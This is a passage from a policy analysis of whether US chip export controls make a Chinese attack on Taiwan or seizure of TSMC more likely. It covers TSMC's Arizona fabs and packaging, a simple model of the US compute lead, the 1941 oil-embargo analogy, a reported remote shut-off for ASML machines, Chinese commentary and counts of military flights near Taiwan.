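The length of the shortage would depend first on TSMC's factories in Arizona. TSMC now plans 12 plants in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). One fab is working so far. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes the state of most of the others, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the dates for installing equipment. Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026) gives the date for the packaging plant.

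| Arizona plant | State in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab, 4 nm | Running at a profit | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab, 3 nm | Building complete, equipment due from the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab, 2 nm and below | Under construction, equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Site preparation in July | No date |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on 4 December | No date |
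| First advanced packaging plant | Early construction | Due to open by 2029 |

The first fab already matters commercially. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. In July 2026 the fab produced its first dies for the GB300, one of Nvidia's leading AI chips.

TSMC had to fly the dies from its Arizona fab to Taiwan for advanced packaging (Saleem 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). If China stopped TSMC's Taiwanese plants tomorrow, the Arizona fab could keep making dies for AI chips, but TSMC could not turn them into finished processors in the United States. The shortage of AI chips would be nearly as bad as if the Arizona fab did not exist.

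Several companies are working on this gap, mostly with target dates in 2028 and 2029. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, will make interposers, the slabs of silicon that connect an AI chip's logic die to its memory, in New York State from the first half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* notes that its agreement with TSMC does not cover the other packaging steps, such as bonding the dies to the interposer and testing the result. In June 2026 TSMC also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). SK Hynix plans to start making high-bandwidth memory in Indiana in the second half of 2029, according to Segye Ilbo's *TSMC, 美서 AI칩 핵심부품까지 조달…‘반도체 생산·패키징 미국서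 완결’ 가시화*, in Korean.

Meanwhile, TSMC is adding far more packaging capacity in Taiwan than in the United States. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* describes a site in Chiayi county that is becoming one of the largest packaging sites in the world. Unless the American plants grow just as fast, most AI chips will still pass through Taiwan even after Arizona can package some of them.

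China's motive to deny the chips depends more on where they are packaged than on how TSMC's overall capacity is split between Taiwan and abroad. AI chips took up nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. Taiwan's economics ministry expects about 15% of advanced capacity to be abroad by 2030. On paper, that could cover the dies for every AI chip made in 2025, if Apple and other customers gave up their production slots. AI's share of the logic is growing, so the same 15% would cover less of the demand in 2030. Even so, a fairly small set of fabs with enough packaging nearby could protect much of America's AI supply.

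TSMC's Arizona plants also depend on Taiwan for more than packaging. The company does its main research in Taiwan, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect the American plants to remain tied to the island until both research and packaging are established in Arizona. Within months of an attack, the working Arizona fab might be short of engineers, spare parts or technical help.

### Samsung, Intel and a possible newcomer

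TSMC's competitors make only a small share of the world's most advanced chips, but in a war Samsung and Intel could prioritize AI chips. Samsung has made chips for Nvidia before, and Intel has an advanced packaging plant in New Mexico.

A chip designer cannot send the same files to a different foundry. Each foundry's process has its own rules, so engineers have to adapt the design and test it again. Ben Thompson of Stratechery says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process. He thinks large American companies avoid Samsung and Intel for this reason, and because a failed chip would cost them far more than a cheaper supplier could save. A company that had already prepared a version for Samsung or Intel would recover much sooner from losing TSMC, but few want to pay for a second version in peacetime.

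Thompson expects the chip shortage to persuade companies to help a TSMC competitor grow before the fear of war does. They are already losing sales because TSMC cannot make enough chips. This shift may be starting. Elon Musk's Terafab, a chip project of Tesla and SpaceX, aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, although Musk says the date is very uncertain. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC has held early talks about using some of Terafab's capacity.

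For now, other foundries would replace only part of the output lost if chip production in Taiwan halted. American companies would probably face a severe shortage of new AI chips for at least two years.

### The closing window

China's motive for denying the chips to rivals should weaken as production moves out of Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Beijing therefore has an incentive to act while a halt in Taiwan's production would still slow American AI significantly. They think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

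Suppose again that China gets 5 units a year from TSMC, so the American lead after two years of peace is 8.6 to 1. To show how fast the motive weakens, the table gives the lead after a two-year halt if some of the 100 units the United States adds each year come from outside Taiwan.

| US supply from outside Taiwan, per year | US lead after a two-year halt |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 4 to 1 |
| 20 units | 5.6 to 1 |
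| 30 units | 6.4 to 1 |
| 50 units | 8 to 1 |
| 60 units | 8.8 to 1 |

At 57 units the attack no longer narrows the lead, but the plans announced so far would leave TSMC short of that. City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* says that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once the announced fabs are finished. If AI chips got priority there, a much higher share of American AI supply could survive, so packaging capacity may determine when an attack would stop narrowing the lead. The planned openings suggest that the effect of a halt on AI will start to fall in about 2028 and will fall much further by the early 2030s.

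Thompson's February 2025 Stratechery article, *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, gives a different reason for China to act soon. Waiting had made sense for Beijing because China's position relative to the United States improved every year. But if the United States is about to develop AI with real military value while China cannot get the chips, waiting becomes dangerous, and Thompson thinks it would then be prudent for Beijing to move "sooner rather than later".

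Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also point to the political calendar. Xi has told China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and the Communist Party holds its next congress late that year. Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028. The order to be ready does not mean Xi has decided to invade, and the two writers list reasons for him to hold back, including a weak economy and corruption scandals in the military.

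China's own chip industry gives Beijing a reason to wait. In the example, if China made 20 units a year at home instead of 5, a two-year halt would leave the American lead at 1.8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. An attack in several years might therefore improve China's relative position more, even if some American production survived. But with 20 units a year, China would also be less far behind in peacetime, at 4.6 to 1, and would have less to gain from attacking. A leader who expected Chinese chips to improve quickly would feel little pressure to attack before the Arizona plants were ready. The risk of an attack before then is greatest if Beijing is pessimistic about its own industry and expects AI to be decisive within a few years.

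### Retaliation and cheaper sabotage

The example's least realistic assumption is that the United States does nothing after losing its chip supply. China's most advanced fabs are as easy to hit as Taiwan's, and Washington could also do a lot of damage without firing at them, by cutting off the foreign parts SMIC needs. If China's output stopped as well, the American lead after two years would be 6.7 to 1. If China also lost a third of its initial computing power to missile strikes or cyberattacks, the lead would be 10 to 1. China would then be further behind than if it had left TSMC alone.

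Beijing also has less drastic ways to slow American AI than attacking Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any country racing for a monopoly on advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Spies could recruit insiders to tamper with training data or chip factories, and hackers could quietly degrade a training run or attack a data centre's cooling and power. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary because these quieter methods would work.

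If they are right, a government that only wanted to stop a particular American project would hardly start a war over Taiwan. But stopping TSMC would slow every American company at once, and probably for longer than a cyberattack could. Sabotage inside the fabs is a middle course, and Beijing might hope to deny responsibility for it, but the machines would have to be out of use for many months to reduce the American lead much.

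### What China would lose along with its rivals

Losing TSMC's AI chips would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. But a missile strike that stopped production of Nvidia's chips would also stop production of processors for Chinese phones. Chinese users and factories still get most of the non-AI chips they want from TSMC, and losing those would hurt China badly.

For denial alone to justify a year-long blockade, Beijing would have to value the setback to American AI at more than the about $1.7 trillion that Bloomberg Economics expects the blockade to cost China. This seems far-fetched if AI is an important industry like any other, but quite possible if Chinese leaders think the United States is about to gain permanent military superiority. Estimates of *D* therefore depend almost entirely on how decisive Beijing expects AI to be, and *D* is much too small to matter if Beijing takes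 a moderate view of AI.

Thompson himself doubted in 2022 that a war would happen. He thought a conflict would destroy both economies, and he feared the controls because they removed one of the economic ties that would make it so destructive.

### How quickly rivals could rebuild

The United States and its allies would also recover faster than China could catch up. Their companies make the best chipmaking equipment, and machines that would have gone to Taiwan could go to Arizona, Japan or South Korea. China would still lack extreme ultraviolet lithography.

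Rebuilding would still take time. Wei says that a new fab takes two to three years to build. After the machines are installed, TSMC may need up to another year to qualify the production lines and raise output, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and does not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027. A government could shorten some of these steps, but it would have to do so without many of the engineers who know how to run the plants.

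If American supply returned to 100 units a year after the two-year halt, and China still had only its own 5, the American lead would rise from 4 to 1 back to 8.6 to 1 within another two years. China would have fought a war to gain a delay of a few years. That would be worthwhile only if Beijing expected to close the gap during the delay, or thought that AI would settle the balance of power in those years.

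## Whether being cut off makes seizing TSMC more attractive

China could deny chips to its rivals just by stopping TSMC's factories, but to use the chips itself, it would need those factories to keep working after the fighting. Export controls might give China a motive to capture them, since a country that cannot buy something might try to take it. McKinney also warns that if Chinese companies fail to find substitutes for TSMC's chips, Beijing could decide that "the only way to get ahead in the computing race" is to take Taiwan's chip industry by force.

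The obstacles holding back Chinese chipmakers would also exist inside a captured TSMC plant, which weakens the argument that being cut off makes seizing TSMC more attractive. The plant would contain machines that SMIC cannot buy, but the foreign companies that supply and service them would have strong reasons to stop doing so.

### When capture beats buying

In the comparison *p* × *G* + *D* > *W* + *a* × *V*, *G* is what China gains by controlling Taiwan, which would include any working factories. Let *q* be the fraction of the TSMC chips China wants that captured plants could supply. An attack would then bring China chips worth *p* × *q* × *V* on average, while peace would bring chips worth *a* × *V*. If only the chips mattered, attacking would be better for China than buying when *q* was larger than *a* / *p*. The table assumes that China has an even chance of winning.

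| Chips from TSMC | Access share since 19 November 2026 | What captured plants would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 5–25% | 10–50% of what China wants |
| Other leading-edge chips | 50–80% | 100–160% |
| Mature chips | Close to 100% | About 200% |

China does better buying phone processors and mature chips than seizing the plants that make them, even if the captured plants ran perfectly. AI chips are different because of the controls. With access to 90% of the chips it wanted, China would have needed captured plants to supply 180% of its demand for seizure to match buying.

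Captured plants would need to make only a small share of TSMC's former output of AI chips to pass the test, because China wants only part of what TSMC makes. If China accounts for about 20% to 25% of world demand, as Nvidia's sales once suggested, that share would be between 2% and 13%. On chips alone, the case against capture therefore holds only if the plants could make almost no AI chips. A war would also harm China in other ways, so chips would be a poor reason to start one.

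### Allison and the oil embargo

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who writes about wars between rising and ruling powers, raised the possibility of a seizure weeks after BIS moved to cut Huawei off from TSMC. In *Could Donald Trump's War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* (The National Interest, 2020), he asked whether the ban could become a modern version of the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan. An article in The Japan Times had made a similar comparison in 2019.

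The oil embargo came after several milder measures. Washington restricted sales of scrap iron and aviation fuel to punish Japan for its wars in Asia, and later added iron, brass and copper. In late July 1941 it froze Japan's assets in the United States. According to South China Morning Post's *Beware a new generation of ‘Washington Warriors’ bent on deterring China*, President Franklin Roosevelt meant to let Japan buy enough oil for its existing operations but not enough to expand the war beyond China. But the officials in charge of the frozen money released none for oil, so the restriction became a complete cut-off.

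The United States had supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. By September 1941 Japan had 50 million barrels left and its navy was burning 2,900 an hour, according to a passage quoted in "The 'Blood and Nukes for Oil' Wars", a chapter of *The Coming China Wars*. At that rate the navy alone would have used up the reserve in just under two years. In December Japan attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering while Japanese forces took South-east Asia and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

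Japan's case does resemble Taiwan's, because Japan depended on a rival for a vital good and had another source within reach of its forces. The embargo also went further than Roosevelt had planned. The November 2026 rule likewise went beyond data centre chips to phone and car chips, although BIS did this deliberately. In one respect China has less of a way out than Japan did. Washington would have resumed oil sales if Japan had stopped expanding, but the chip controls come with no such offer.

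China does not face a deadline like Japan's, however. Chips keep working for years, whereas fuel is used up, so Chinese leaders see a widening gap with the United States rather than a date on which their forces stop moving. Allison thought a seizure unlikely, partly because he expected the ban to be "more bark than bite". The ban proved stronger than he expected. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei within months and later rules went much further, but China has not invaded in the six years since. Beijing may be waiting until its forces are stronger, but a chip ban does not bring on a war as quickly as an oil embargo can.

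### Why a chip factory is harder to use than an oil field

An army that captures an oil field can pump the oil. Dutch crews wrecked many wells and refineries in the East Indies before Japanese troops reached them, but Japan restored most of the pre-war output by 1943. It lost the benefit of that oil only when American submarines sank its tankers.

Pham and Scholten argue that no conqueror could do the same with TSMC, because its factories need supplies from several countries. They accept that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favour a Chinese invasion. They call the network of suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

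Making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Much simplified, the work goes like this:

1. Engineers design the circuit with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens. The foundry turns the design into masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip.
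2. A machine from a company such as Applied Materials lays a very thin film on the silicon wafer.
3. The foundry coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material that comes mostly from Japan. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine from ASML then projects the finest patterns onto it.
4. An etching machine, often from Lam Research, cuts the pattern into the film.
5. Instruments from KLA look for defects a few nanometres across, and engineers adjust the earlier steps.

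Steps 2 to 5 repeat dozens of times for each wafer.

A captured plant would run short of these inputs at different speeds. It could do without new design software for a while by reusing the masks on site. Photoresist spoils, so a stockpile would help for months but not for years. The EUV machines, which contain German light sources and optics, would probably stop sooner. People quoted in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* said the machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC's engineers can do some of the routine maintenance, so the machines might last longer if those engineers had parts and were willing to help.

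Collins and Erickson (2023) suggest in *Silicon Hegemon* that TSMC's staff could refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control, or quietly sabotage the equipment. Simply taking less care would ruin many chips. If each of 1,000 manufacturing steps succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips work, but at 99.9% only 37% do.

Even if China captured TSMC, it would also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea, to make many of the AI chips that the controls deny it.

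### Switching the machines off remotely

ASML and TSMC can disable their most advanced machines if China invades Taiwan, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024). ASML regularly services and updates the EUV machines, and people familiar with the matter said it could use the same access to shut them down. They said ASML told the Dutch government this after officials asked what would happen in an invasion.

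The sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. McKinney writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but the Bloomberg account in Bangkok Post describes only simulations of an invasion, which the government ran to assess the risks. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory inoperable, but he didn't mention a switch.

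McKinney, who supports the idea, points out that the signal would have to reach the machines. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before landing troops. He thinks the satellite service that Taiwan was arranging in 2024 would be easy to jam. ASML could send the signal early, but it would then shut down the world's main source of advanced chips over an invasion that might not come.

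The shut-off reportedly covers only EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet machines, which TSMC used for its original 7-nanometre process, would be unaffected.

### Whether Chinese engineers could restart the plants

Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators in October 2022 that China could not keep TSMC producing if it seized the company, because production depends on parts and equipment from abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. David Sacks likewise argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that Washington could make the plants useless to China simply by barring American companies from supporting them.

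McKinney thinks such assurances were almost an invitation to take TSMC. He expects that, given time, Chinese engineers would find a "good enough" way to run the plants, as they did with deep ultraviolet machines. He thinks they would probably fail at first because of the supply chain, but might succeed within ten years, and that Beijing may think that far ahead.

Events since 2022 partly support his view. Days after BIS published its October 2022 rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped supplying Chinese companies with equipment for advanced chips and began withdrawing staff from the plants of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. YMTC kept producing and has increasingly used Chinese tools. But its memory chips do not need EUV, and SMIC learned to make 7-nanometre chips on machines that ASML had legally sold it. Nobody has yet kept an EUV production line running without ASML's help.

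China may be getting closer to obtaining EUV technology. After Washington raised concerns that the technology had leaked to China, ASML said that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or a part designed for one, and that the machines need continuing maintenance by its own staff, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

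A Chinese EUV industry would make captured plants easier to run, but it would also give China less need to capture them. The motive would be strongest during a fairly short period when Chinese engineers could maintain ASML's machines but could not yet build many themselves. Before then, captured plants would probably offer China 7-nanometre chips at best, which SMIC already makes. China would get more chips like Huawei's, but none that match Nvidia's latest.

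### Taking control without an invasion

The suppliers might behave differently if China gained control of the factories without fighting. Collins and Erickson imagine China starting live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027 that frighten off shipping for three months. China's state chip fund and SMIC then offer to buy 51% of TSMC, whose value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The stake would cost about $153 billion at that price. If Taiwan accepts, Beijing will protect ships and aircraft travelling to the island.

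In this scenario the plants are undamaged and the staff are still at work. Collins and Erickson think American allies, and powerful interests in the United States, might well refuse to cut TSMC off, because their economies depend on it. ASML and the Japanese chemical makers currently obey American restrictions on China, but Collins and Erickson expect this could change if Washington failed to keep the routes to Taiwan open.

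Pham and Scholten disagree. They think pressure on Taiwan short of war would give everyone in the supply chain a strong reason to act against China, since any disruption in Taiwan would affect them all. Both outcomes seem possible. Washington could put a Chinese-owned TSMC under the same equipment rules as SMIC, but it would then lose its own supply of TSMC chips. The threat would be more convincing once TSMC's Arizona plants can package the chips they make.

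Collins and Erickson themselves call the scenario improbable, and Taiwan's government could block the sale. But it is still the most plausible way for China to get working factories, and being cut off from AI chips makes it more tempting to China.

### Chokepoints in past crises

Pham and Scholten base their argument partly on *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), a study of all international crises and whether they escalated. Unlike older research on trade and war, it considers how much of a traded good's inputs come from other countries, an idea already proposed in a conference version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023). Ordinary trade gives countries a reason to avoid war because fighting would stop the trade. Goods with many foreign inputs should deter more, because an attacker cannot get the inputs by conquering the place that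 makes the final product.

Pham and Scholten's 2026 study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records the conditions present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly go with an outcome. They then use the chip industry as a case study. They conclude that trade of this kind makes conflict less likely on the whole, and that moving production home could unintentionally make it more likely.

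The method finds patterns but does not measure how much a chokepoint lowers the risk of war. The data cover only crises, so they can show what keeps a crisis from escalating but offer little evidence about disputes that never became crises. The chip industry is also so concentrated that few past cases can resemble it.

Research on trade in general is less encouraging for Taiwan. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito finds that pairs of democracies are less likely to have military disputes the more they trade, but that the link is weak or almost absent when one side is authoritarian. This doesn't refute Pham and Scholten, who expect the content of trade to matter more than its volume, but it does suggest caution in applying a pattern drawn from many kinds of government to a decision by Xi Jinping.

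Export controls weaken the threat of cutting off chipmaking supplies to punish an attack, because China already goes without ASML's best machines. But China would still find a captured TSMC hard to run, because it lacks the necessary machines, parts and experience.

### Threatening to destroy the factories

In 2021, McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to disable the plants, so that China would have no hope of capturing them intact. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later made a similar case, comparing disabling the plants to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940 to keep it from the Germans.

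Council on Foreign Relations analyst David Sacks objects that the threat is unnecessary, for the reasons above, and helps Beijing politically. In early 2023 Chinese state media began talking about an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and Taiwan's defence minister publicly rejected any American plan to blow up TSMC. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, warned that destroying the plants would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year.

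McKinney answers that an invasion would already have caused most of that damage, and that keeping the plants intact would mean buying sensitive chips from occupied Taiwan. Other critics objected that destroying the plants would make the worst outcome permanent. He replies that the threat works for that reason, since Beijing would have no prospect of running the plants later. He prefers the remote shut-off to explosives because it is less likely to be triggered by accident and involves the Dutch as well as Taiwan.

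The threat is hard to believe, though. Whoever gave the order would be destroying Taiwan's largest industry after the threat had failed, and Taiwan's people would still need jobs after a defeat. Japan's attack on the East Indies is a poor precedent too, since Japan knew that the Dutch might destroy the oil wells and attacked anyway.

A larger weakness is that the threat to disable the factories deters only a government that wants to use them. If Beijing wanted to cut off American companies' chip supply, Taiwan would help it by carrying out the threat.

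### Which motive the controls strengthen more

The controls strengthen China's motive to deny its rivals TSMC's chips more than its motive to capture the plants. Each cut in China's supply of AI chips adds to both motives, but missiles are enough to stop production, while capturing the plants is useful only if they keep running. The equipment bans make that less likely because they have kept China from gaining the experience and spare parts it would need.

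The prospect of capturing TSMC could still influence Beijing if its leaders overestimated their ability to run the plants. In 2020 Allison consulted people at leading American and British chip companies and judged that seizing TSMC could give China one to two years to develop its own technology. Chinese leaders may be getting similar advice from their own industry, and nobody can disprove it without a war.

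## What Beijing has said and done since the controls

The case that the controls make an attack more likely rests so far on incentives. If Beijing were responding to those incentives, Chinese officials or strategists would sometimes link the chip bans to the use of force, and military pressure on Taiwan would rise after each tightening of the rules by more than politics in Taipei and Washington could explain.

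A few Chinese commentators have talked about seizing TSMC, but none of them speaks for the government. The timing of Chinese military flights near Taiwan has closely matched political events but has had little relation to the chip rules. Beijing has retaliated against the controls, sometimes within days, but with economic measures.

### Chen Wenling's call to seize TSMC

The remark that Western writers quote most often is from a speech by Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, at Renmin University in Beijing on 30 May 2022. The Japan Times (2022) quotes her as saying that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions on China like sanctions against Russia, we must recover Taiwan". She added that China "must seize TSMC" in rebuilding its supply chains.

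Her centre is a government-run research group under China's top economic planning agency, and McKinney notes that she had worked in the research office of the State Council, China's cabinet. She is therefore close to economic policymakers, but she has no known role in decisions about Taiwan or the armed forces.

The sanctions she had in mind went far beyond chips. Three months earlier, Western governments had frozen much of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut large Russian banks off from the SWIFT payments network and stopped most chip exports to Russia. Washington has since heavily restricted chip exports to China but has not sanctioned China's reserves or its main banks, so her condition has not been met. She spoke four months before the first broad controls on AI chips, so she was not reacting to them.

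Chen also objected to TSMC's plans for Arizona. She described TSMC as a company that originally belonged to China and said that Beijing must not let the company's transfer to the United States fully succeed, according to eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions, says economist*. In the extracts Chinascope published in *China's Government Scholar*, she urges China to identify which of its advantages would frighten its opponents enough to slow their attempts to cut its supply chains. Most of this fits the capture motive, but her wish to keep the factories out of American hands is closer to denial.

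Two months after the October 2022 rule, Chen Feng, a columnist for the nationalist website Guancha, called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard for China's economic transformation". McKinney cites the passage as evidence that Chinese thinkers consider the chips in their thinking about Taiwan. The column's title, though, describes the dawn of *peaceful* unification as quietly rising. Chen Feng expected China to gain from the industry after a settlement, which makes Taiwan more attractive to Beijing but is a poor reason to bomb it.

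### What officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have talked about TSMC mainly to accuse others of wanting to destroy it. After McKinney and Harris's 2021 proposal to disable the plants, the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy towards the island, published a full-page rebuttal on its website. McKinney sees this as the start of a campaign to divide Taiwan from the United States. Beijing evidently thought the subject useful for propaganda, but the rebuttal does not show whether Beijing wants the plants.

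Chinese officials and scholars give other reasons for unifying with Taiwan. Liu Jieyi, then head of the Taiwan Affairs Office, tied unification to China's "national rejuvenation" in a speech two weeks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei (Liu 2022). Weeks after the October 2022 rule, Yuan Zheng, deputy director of the Institute of American Studies at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that unification was only a matter of time if China kept strengthening itself (reported in Hai 2022). Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at Tsinghua University, told CNBC in May 2022 that China would use force only as a last resort (Tsinghua University Center for International Security and Strategy 2022).

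None of these arguments depends on chips, but that doesn't mean chips are irrelevant. The claim that they are comes mostly from outside China. McKinney attributes it to opinion writers in Taiwan's English-language press, and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations has made a similar argument.

Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, discusses the controls directly in *面对美国的科技脱钩,中国必须建立集成电路的产业基础*, which calls for answering American restrictions with a domestic chip industry. He argues that Chinese firms should buy from one another, which the controls make easier, and that Beijing should use access to its huge market as leverage.

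Beijing's public silence about using force over the chip controls is only modest evidence that nobody there is considering it. Beijing calls Taiwan an internal matter, and saying that an American chip ban could justify a war would undercut that position and invite more bans. But Chinese military researchers publish on sensitive targets. In 2022 a team at a Beijing military institute called for China to be able to disable or destroy Starlink, the American satellite network. If planners saw TSMC as a target worth hitting to slow American AI, one might expect a similar paper by now.

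### Counting the flights

Taiwan's defence ministry has published reports on Chinese military aircraft since September 2020. The longest series counts aircraft entering the island's air defence identification zone, a buffer well outside its territorial airspace where Taiwan expects aircraft to identify themselves. A wider series counts every Chinese military aircraft the ministry detects nearby.

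The table's zone figures for 2021 to 2023 come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), and those for 2024 come from CSIS's *China Escalates Cross-Strait Military Activity Under Taiwan President William Lai*. The other figures up to 2025 come from a report by Taiwan's ruling party, carried in The Hans India's *Chinese military aircraft incursions near Taiwan increased 15-fold in last five years*. The 2026 figures come from Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update*, published by a research project at George Mason University.

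| Year | Aircraft entering the zone | All aircraft detected | Main changes in US chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | – | May and August: Huawei cut off |
| 2021 | 972 | – | None |
| 2022 | 1,738 | – | October: AI chips |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4,734 | October: limits tightened |
| 2024 | 3,075 | 5,107 | November: letter to TSMC |
| 2025 | – | 5,709 | January: foundry rule |
| 2026, to October | – | 2,264 | January: H200 policy loosened; May: firms abroad |

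The number of aircraft entering the zone fell slightly in 2023, but the ruling party's report treats the two series as one, so its figures jump from 1,738 in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023. A reader could easily mistake that jump for an effect of the October 2022 rule.

### Politics as the rival explanation

The flights became routine in the same summer that Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. Foundries had until 14 September 2020 to deliver Huawei's last wafers, and the ministry's first report covered flights on 16 September. But those flights were part of an exercise responding to a visit by Keith Krach, a senior State Department official, and a similar exercise had followed the US health secretary's visit in August. China had also been sending more aircraft since Tsai Ing-wen took office in 2016, according to *China's military coercion of Taiwan*, by the Australian defence think tank ASPI.

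Pelosi's visit to Taipei, two months before the October 2022 rule, is the biggest obstacle to blaming the rule for the increase in Chinese military flights near Taiwan. In August more than 440 aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone. Over 300 of them crossed the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait that Chinese pilots had mostly respected for decades. The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts the daily average at 2.56 aircraft before the visit and 6.06 from then until March 2023. Without August, the later average is still just under five, so flights remained higher in the months after the rule. The increase began before the rule, but these figures can't separate the effects of the rule and the visit.

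Pressure fell after the October 2023 tightening. Only 238 aircraft entered the zone from December 2023 to February 2024, compared with 446 a year earlier. The institute thinks this was because Beijing did not want to seem to be intimidating voters before Taiwan's presidential election in January. Flights surged when Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, became president in May. Of the roughly 2,000 aircraft that entered the zone by 10 September, more than 1,400 came after his inauguration, and all of them came at least two months before BIS wrote to TSMC.

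China's large exercises fit the political calendar just as well.

| Exercise | Political event shortly before | Latest major US chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | August 2020 |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | Tsai's meeting with Speaker Kevin McCarthy | October 2022 |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | Lai's inauguration | October 2023 |
| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | October 2023 |
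| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Lai's speech calling China a "foreign hostile force" | January 2025 |
| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | US arms package for Taiwan | December 2025 (a loosening) |

The time between a new US chip rule and China's next military exercise around Taiwan has ranged from under three months to two years, and the most recent exercise came after the US loosened its controls.

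### The quiet air and busy sea of 2026

China sent about half as many aircraft near Taiwan in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Washington had just loosened its policy on the H200, which a supporter of the argument could cite. But few if any H200s arrived, and the monthly count fell from 274 in May to 208 in June after BIS tightened the rules for Chinese firms abroad on 31 May.

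Diplomacy better explains the timing of the flights. Connell counts 82 flights between 15 and 18 September, just before Beijing announced Xi's state visit to Washington, and 15 between 24 and 28 September, during and just after the visit. He adds that the timing is the only evidence of Beijing's intent.

Taiwan detected no more than 46 Chinese coast guard and other government ships in any month from January to May, then 110 in June and 165 in October. The jump, which came right after the May notice, is the closest match in the record to what the argument predicts. But that notice only confirmed a rule from 2023, so it would be an odd reason to send more ships. China's coast guard has presented its patrols east of Taiwan as law enforcement in waters that Beijing claims, which points to a dispute over sovereignty.

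It is too early to say how Beijing's forces will respond to the November rule. Taiwan reported 49 Chinese military aircraft on 3 November, the highest daily figure of the year, according to *Taiwán detecta el mayor número de aeronaves de guerra chinas* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, but that was 13 days before BIS announced the rule. On 22 November, three days after the rule took effect, Taiwan reported 24, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta 24 aeronaves militares chinas cerca de la isla* (2026). Any later rise will be hard to attribute to the rule, because Taiwan's ruling party has since made large gains in local elections, as Ha's *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (2026) reports.

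Even a complete record of flights would be only weak evidence for or against the argument. Daily patrols wear down Taiwan's air force and intimidate its voters, and Beijing could become more ready to attack without sending more aircraft. There have also been only a handful of major tightenings of the controls in six years, and a modest effect from any of them would be hard to detect amid the much larger response to an event like Pelosi's visit.

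### What American intelligence expects

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026 by ODNI, the office that coordinates America's spy agencies, judges that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. The 2024 and 2025 assessments made no such judgement about intentions, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*.

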